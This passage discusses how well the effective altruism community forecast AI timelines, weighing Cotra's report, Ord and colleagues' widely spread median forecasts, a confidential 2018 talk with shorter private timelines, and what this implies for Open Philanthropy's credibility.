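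One commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared others would hear that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If that reasoning was common, the community's public forecasts were systematically later than its private ones. The commenter wished people would publish hashes of beliefs they could not share. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which hides the text but lets its writer prove later that it has not changed.

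If the report represented the community, its late median counts against the community's foresight, and its good forecast of spending on training counts in favour. If most members privately expected AI in the 2030s, they may have been better forecasters than their best-known document suggests. But a defender who sets the report aside as one employee's opinion when discussing dates cannot fairly use it as evidence of the community's foresight on training budgets.

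Ord and his seven colleagues shared an employer and many assumptions, yet their median forecasts for AGI spanned 55 years. At least one of them would have looked roughly right if AGI had arrived in the 2020s, the 2030s, the 2050s or the 2070s. The report's method represented the community better than its date did, since even Kokotajlo, who expected AI much sooner, wanted every discussion of timelines to begin with Cotra's framework.

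An outsider deciding in 2020 how seriously to take the community could not have consulted Ord's curves or the advisers' confidential talk. The detailed forecast available was Cotra's, along with Karnofsky's claim of at least a 10% chance by 2036. Open Philanthropy's advisers could use both the public and private forecasts, so shorter private timelines would be a better defence of the foundation's grants than of the advice it gave everyone else.
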